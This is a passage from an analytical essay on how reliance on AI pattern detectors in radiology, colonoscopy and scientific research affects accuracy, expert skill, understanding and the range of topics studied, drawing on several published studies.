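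They also imagine a future version of AlphaFold that predicts a protein structure no current method could determine. An automated process then uses the structure to design a cure for baldness, and nobody knows the principles behind the prediction. They think it would be natural to say that the structure had been discovered. If that is right, much of science could in principle produce one useful discovery after another that no one can explain.

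Duede and Friedman defend a claim about discovery, and whether such a sequence would also count as progress depends on what progress is. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, so reliable predictions could be enough. Finnur Dellsén holds that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Someone who only reads off a program's predictions has arguably not grasped how to make them. Bird's view seems closer to how people would judge the baldness cure, since patients would surely call it progress. But that shows only that medicine had progressed, because a biologist who wanted to know how proteins fold would be no closer to an answer.

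Understanding has practical uses besides satisfying curiosity and any effect on which topics researchers choose to study. Duede and Friedman concede that asking discoverers to explain their findings helps other scientists decide which ones deserve more work, and that automated laboratories would need some other way to do this. They use Ignaz Semmelweis to make a different point, but his case also shows the harm a missing explanation can do. In Vienna in 1847 he found that fewer women died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. He could only suggest that doctors were carrying some kind of matter from corpses, and many colleagues rejected his advice. Twenty years later Joseph Lister, who had read Louis Pasteur's work on microbes, reasoned that the same sort of cause must be at work in surgical wounds. He began to treat wounds, dressings and instruments with carbolic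 acid, which he would not have known to do from Semmelweis's death rates alone.

A machine might eventually make this kind of extension too, by testing one treatment after another until it found that disinfecting wounds and instruments worked. Lister could skip most of those tests because he knew he was trying to kill germs.

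## What reliance does to experts and to research

Lister was a practising surgeon, so he could judge for himself whether his patients' wounds were healing. If doctors and scientists let detectors do more of their looking, fewer people may be able to judge a detector's work this way. This worry combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: experts will accept wrong results, they will lose the skill to work without a detector, and researchers will concentrate on the questions AI answers well.

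### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

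Those figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study that compared radiologists working with and without AI. Its 60 mammograms included 14 where the AI had missed a cancer and 14 where it had raised a false alarm. On the missed cancers, radiologists working alone had 32% higher sensitivity than those using the AI. Some radiologists apparently stopped looking because the AI had flagged nothing.

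The AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In ordinary screening, only about six women in 1,000 have a cancer that the AI could miss, so this kind of harm would be rare. But radiologists who keep seeing mistakes may become suspicious, whereas a detector that is nearly always right gives them little reason to stay alert. The study may therefore exaggerate how often wrong advice would do harm and understate how readily radiologists would follow it.

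### Ignoring right advice

People who read scans can also do badly by trusting a detector too little. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 50 radiologists and 75 novices (other doctors and trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Everyone read each scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus marks on the scan. The AI was correct on 80% of the scans. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the same study.

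The participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were unsure. The difference in lost accuracy arose partly because the study included 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, which gave participants four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. A participant who rejected 10% of the correct answers and accepted 30% of the wrong ones would make four mistakes by trusting the AI too little and three by trusting it too much, even though she would be three times as likely to accept any given wrong answer as to reject any given correct one.

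*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar result from simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals worked on knee scans, heart tracings and other material. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a more common mistake than following bad advice. They gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. They might have followed the AI more if they had seen its answer first.

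Sometimes doctors are right to ignore a detector. According to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, Cody Savage and colleagues found that an AI system for detecting brain bleeds made radiologists neither more accurate nor faster. The radiologists alone had done better than the AI alone, so following it more often might have made them worse. AI help also affects radiologists differently. Axis Imaging News reports that in research led by Harvard Medical School, it interfered with some radiologists' readings, for reasons the researchers do not yet fully understand.

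Where cancer is rare, most flags from a detector like REDMOD would be false alarms, so radiologists' agreement with the AI is a poor measure of success. It matters more whether a radiologist orders the next test after a flag.

### Whether explanations help

In the brain-scan trial, the AI's marks on the scan made readers less likely to reject correct advice. When the AI was right and marked its finding, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For example, if unaided readers were right 80% of the time, this would bring them to about 88%. This comparison covers only the scans where the AI was right, so it doesn't show whether the marks also made wrong advice more convincing. Readers didn't save a significant amount of time, probably because they had to check the marks.

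The Radiological Society of North America describes another experiment, in which Paul Yi and colleagues gave doctors AI advice on chest X-rays with one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation highlights part of the image, and a global one shows similar images from past cases.

| | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
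| When the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors with local explanations scored 7.5 points higher when the AI was right and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. On these figures, local explanations would improve overall results with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. The type of explanation mattered much less than whether the advice was correct, though part of the effect of incorrect advice may be due to the AI being wrong about harder cases. Yi says that doctors with local explanations tended to trust the AI more quickly whether or not it was right.

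An explanation could still be useful if it revealed that a detector was relying on a shortcut. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with models they had deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them, so the explanations did little to alert clinicians to the bias.

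Heat maps may make an AI's mistakes more persuasive. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. Such errors are realistic, but six readers are too few to settle how much the heat maps added to the AI's influence.

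The effect of an explanation also seems to depend on who receives it. Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of AI explanation in a 2026 study of skin disease. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people without medical training became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Primary care doctors did best with the AI's prediction alone. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* notes that the untrained people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians listed possible diagnoses. Expertise may therefore not account for the whole difference between the groups.

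All these experiments used conditions that people can often recognise in an image, so a doctor can often check a mark by eye. She can't do that with a pancreas that looks normal, so a mark on it could make her more confident without making her more accurate. But because the organ looks healthy to her, she also has a reason to reject the flag, which the brain-scan readers often didn't have. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether doctors would trust REDMOD too much or too little.

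### Colonoscopists who went back to working without AI

A doctor who does well with a detector may still become worse at working without one. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. AI systems draw a box on the screen around possible polyps. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

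*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

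Nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI, so changes between the two periods, and not just chance or a loss of skill, could have lowered the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions differences in the patients, the season and longer-term trends. The endoscopists were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those done with AI. When they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Since AI usually raises the detection rate, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. But a loss of skill could also explain this, because it could lower detection both with and without AI.

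A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
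|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced |
| When the later unaided examinations took place | While the same endoscopists used AI for other patients | After they had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 30.0% |

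For experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds of a detection after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate, after adjusting for other factors, was 0.69. So the Norwegian results allow for a modest loss of skill but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The Norwegian study might still have missed a loss confined to tiny polyps, where AI helps most.

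The evidence on less experienced endoscopists is weaker. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase came, on average, about 17 months after the phase before AI. Trainees normally improve in that time, so a steady detection rate could hide some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also held steady.

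Both results could be right if the effect is temporary. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on. An endoscopist used to waiting for the AI's box might search less widely without it at first, then recover after a few weeks. That would be more a lapse of habit than a loss of skill, but it would be no better for a patient whose adenoma was missed.

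### More disease found with AI

Randomised trials show that AI helps endoscopists while they are using it. Knowable Magazine reports that an analysis of 43 trials found that colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* also reports better detection, but says the gain is mostly in tiny polyps and that no long-term studies yet show fewer deaths from cancer. AI also led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. The evidence for a benefit is stronger in breast screening. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers, with no increase in cancers appearing between screenings.

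In everyday colonoscopy the benefit is less certain. In Norway, AI raised the detection rate of less experienced endoscopists from 31.9% to 39.5% but had no measurable effect on that of experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest giving AI mainly to trainees. That makes sense for today's patients, but trainees also have the most left to learn, and the study's last phase was too small to show whether AI had slowed their learning.

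These trials don't contradict the Polish study, because they measured performance with AI and the Polish study measured performance without it. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28% of patients before she starts using AI, and afterwards in 34% with it and 22% without it. If she uses AI for more than half of her patients, she will find adenomas in more patients overall than before. Her patients will do worse if the system is often broken or unavailable.

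Most trials are also too short to detect a slow loss of skill. The endoscopists in them learned to find polyps without AI, so the results measure what AI adds to existing skills. A trial in 2040, with endoscopists who had never worked without AI, might have different results.

Endoscopists can lose their skill at spotting polyps, which are visible, but no radiologist can read REDMOD's textures by eye in the first place. Still, the two radiologists in the REDMOD study did flag some of the cancers, possibly including some that REDMOD missed. If radiologists stopped looking closely at any pancreas that REDMOD didn't flag, they could miss cancers they would otherwise have caught.

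### Illusions of understanding

The claim about research is harder to test because it concerns what whole fields study. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more and understand less. They sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate produces data to stand in for real measurements or people, a Quant analyses data too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter judges papers. Detectors are closest to the Quant, which some scientists hope will find predictive features that people cannot grasp.

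Messeri and Crockett think that scientists who trust such tools are open to three illusions:

- The illusion of explanatory depth is believing that one understands something more deeply than one does. A researcher whose model predicts a disease with 97% accuracy may feel that she understands the disease, although a very accurate model can have little to do with how the disease works.
- The illusion of exploratory breadth is believing that one is considering every testable hypothesis when one is considering only those that AI can test. For example, researchers might neglect a disease too rare to supply thousands of scans without noticing that they had done so.
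- The illusion of objectivity is believing that an AI tool has no point of view, or can represent all of them. In fact its training data and its developers' choices shape its results. REDMOD's flags look neutral, but they depend on how its developers weighed missed cancers against false alarms.

The illusion of explanatory depth has the best evidence behind it. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, and so did students who answered test questions with AI. Most of this evidence isn't about scientists at work, however, and an opaque detector may be less likely to produce the illusion than a search engine. A doctor who sees nothing wrong with a flagged pancreas can tell that she doesn't understand why it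 was flagged. She may be more prone to the illusion once someone gives her a plausible explanation, such as disrupted tissue.

The other two illusions could affect a whole field. Messeri and Crockett compare such a field to a farm with a single crop, which is efficient until a pest arrives that can attack every plant. If most laboratories used the same model, they would share its blind spots, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. This warning is reasonable, but Messeri and Crockett don't measure how often this happens.

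Messeri and Crockett think the risks of using AI in research may be low when scientists use it for routine work or for tasks they could do themselves, such as writing code within their competence. By that standard, using a detector to find patterns nobody can see is one of the riskier uses, but it is also one where people have the most to learn from the machine, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero.

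### Scientists who publish more on fewer topics

The largest attempt to measure narrowing is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published by Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026. It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

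Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. The researchers used software to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar lists, then drew batches of papers and measured how widely the lists in each batch were spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in more than 70% of the over 200 sub-fields.

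Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science with AI and science without it, so their measurements can't show that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics", as they claim. A new cluster of papers on protein structure reduces the range of biology only if the scientists who wrote them would otherwise have studied something more unusual. The study may point to such a shift, but AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so the direct effect on science as a whole was probably small over most of this period.

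AI papers might also cluster around certain topics without AI changing anyone's interests. Hao and colleagues found that topics with plenty of data attracted more AI research, as expected given that machine learning needs data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding made almost no difference. Papers that use a particular telescope would also cluster around whatever it can observe. A fair comparison would therefore set AI papers against papers that use some other single technique.

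*When AI Meets Science* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a larger share of AI papers than of other papers, by about 20 percentage points. Papers that reported non-AI methods were about as varied in topic as papers that reported no methods, so using a method does not by itself go with narrower topics. But "non-AI methods" covers thousands of techniques, and papers using any one of them might cluster as much as AI papers do.

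The advantages for individual scientists may partly result from how the study classified people. In the career analysis, Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI scientist. Suppose every paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI, whoever writes it. A scientist with 100 papers then has about a 53% chance of counting as an AI scientist, while one with five papers has about a 4% chance. Prolific scientists would be heavily over-represented among AI scientists even if AI did nothing for productivity. The advantage persisted when the study compared people with similar early careers, so classification is less likely to explain all of it. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

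They also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, a pattern they call "lonely crowds". A more favourable reading is possible, because biologists who study unrelated proteins may all cite AlphaFold and have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics, on average, than those that cited a given non-AI paper. AI papers might therefore cover a narrow range of topics as a group and still be useful across a wide range of subjects.

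*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, found that papers using AI were more novel on average, both in how they combined existing ideas and in introducing new ones. This is compatible with Hao's result, because a thousand papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still concern the same few problems. This finding is also a correlation, and scientists who like to experiment may be quicker to take up AI.

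The effect could also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical work by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills in gaps between things people already know. Weak or moderate AI makes this gap-filling easier, so scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel research only when AI becomes good enough. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to project Hao's figures forward, since most of them come from decades of older machine learning. Hao's data also mix all kinds of AI use, from standard statistics to image recognition, so they are weak evidence about whether research narrows because of tools that detect patterns people cannot see.

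### From lost skill to weaker checks

These effects could reinforce each other. If endoscopists who rely on AI become worse at finding polyps, they will supply worse labels for the next detector and be less able to notice its mistakes. That detector may then miss more polyps, and endoscopists who rely on it would see even fewer examples of what it misses.

Suppose a hospital's patients have 1,000 polyps. The detector finds 900 but always misses the other 100, which are flat, so its true sensitivity is 90%. The endoscopists used to find 60 of the flat polyps themselves, but after some years of relying on the detector they find only 40. The hospital takes its own records as ground truth.

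| | Before the loss of skill | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat polyps the endoscopists record | 60 | 40 |
| All recorded polyps | 960 | 940 |
| Detector's apparent sensitivity | 94% | 96% |
| Flat polyps that count as normal tissue | 40 | 60 |

The detector hasn't changed, but it now looks better because the endoscopists have become worse. A new detector trained on these records would also learn from 60 flat polyps labelled as normal tissue, instead of 40. As with other faulty labels, collecting more labels of the same kind would not help.

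Neither colonoscopy study measured this loop, because both only counted detections and didn't train a new detector on what the endoscopists had recorded. The Polish study is some evidence for the loss of skill that would start the loop, and the Norwegian trial is some evidence against it. To measure the rest of the loop, researchers could ask endoscopists to label the same stored videos before and after a year with AI, train one detector on each set of labels, and test both against polyps confirmed by repeat examinations.

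A related loop, without experts, occurs when generative models learn from the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that rare cases disappear first. Flat polyps could disappear from a hospital's records in a similar way, but the comparison is loose because endoscopists and laboratories add information that didn't come from the detector.

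Developers can also weaken the loop by getting labels from sources other than routine readings. For example, several experts can review a recording slowly, or a laboratory can examine the tissue. REDMOD's labels came from later diagnoses, so they would suffer less if radiologists became worse at reading scans of the pancreas. But those diagnoses often depend on a pathologist who examines tissue under a microscope, and pathologists are starting to use detectors too. If their unaided skill declined, even labels based on outcomes could become less reliable.
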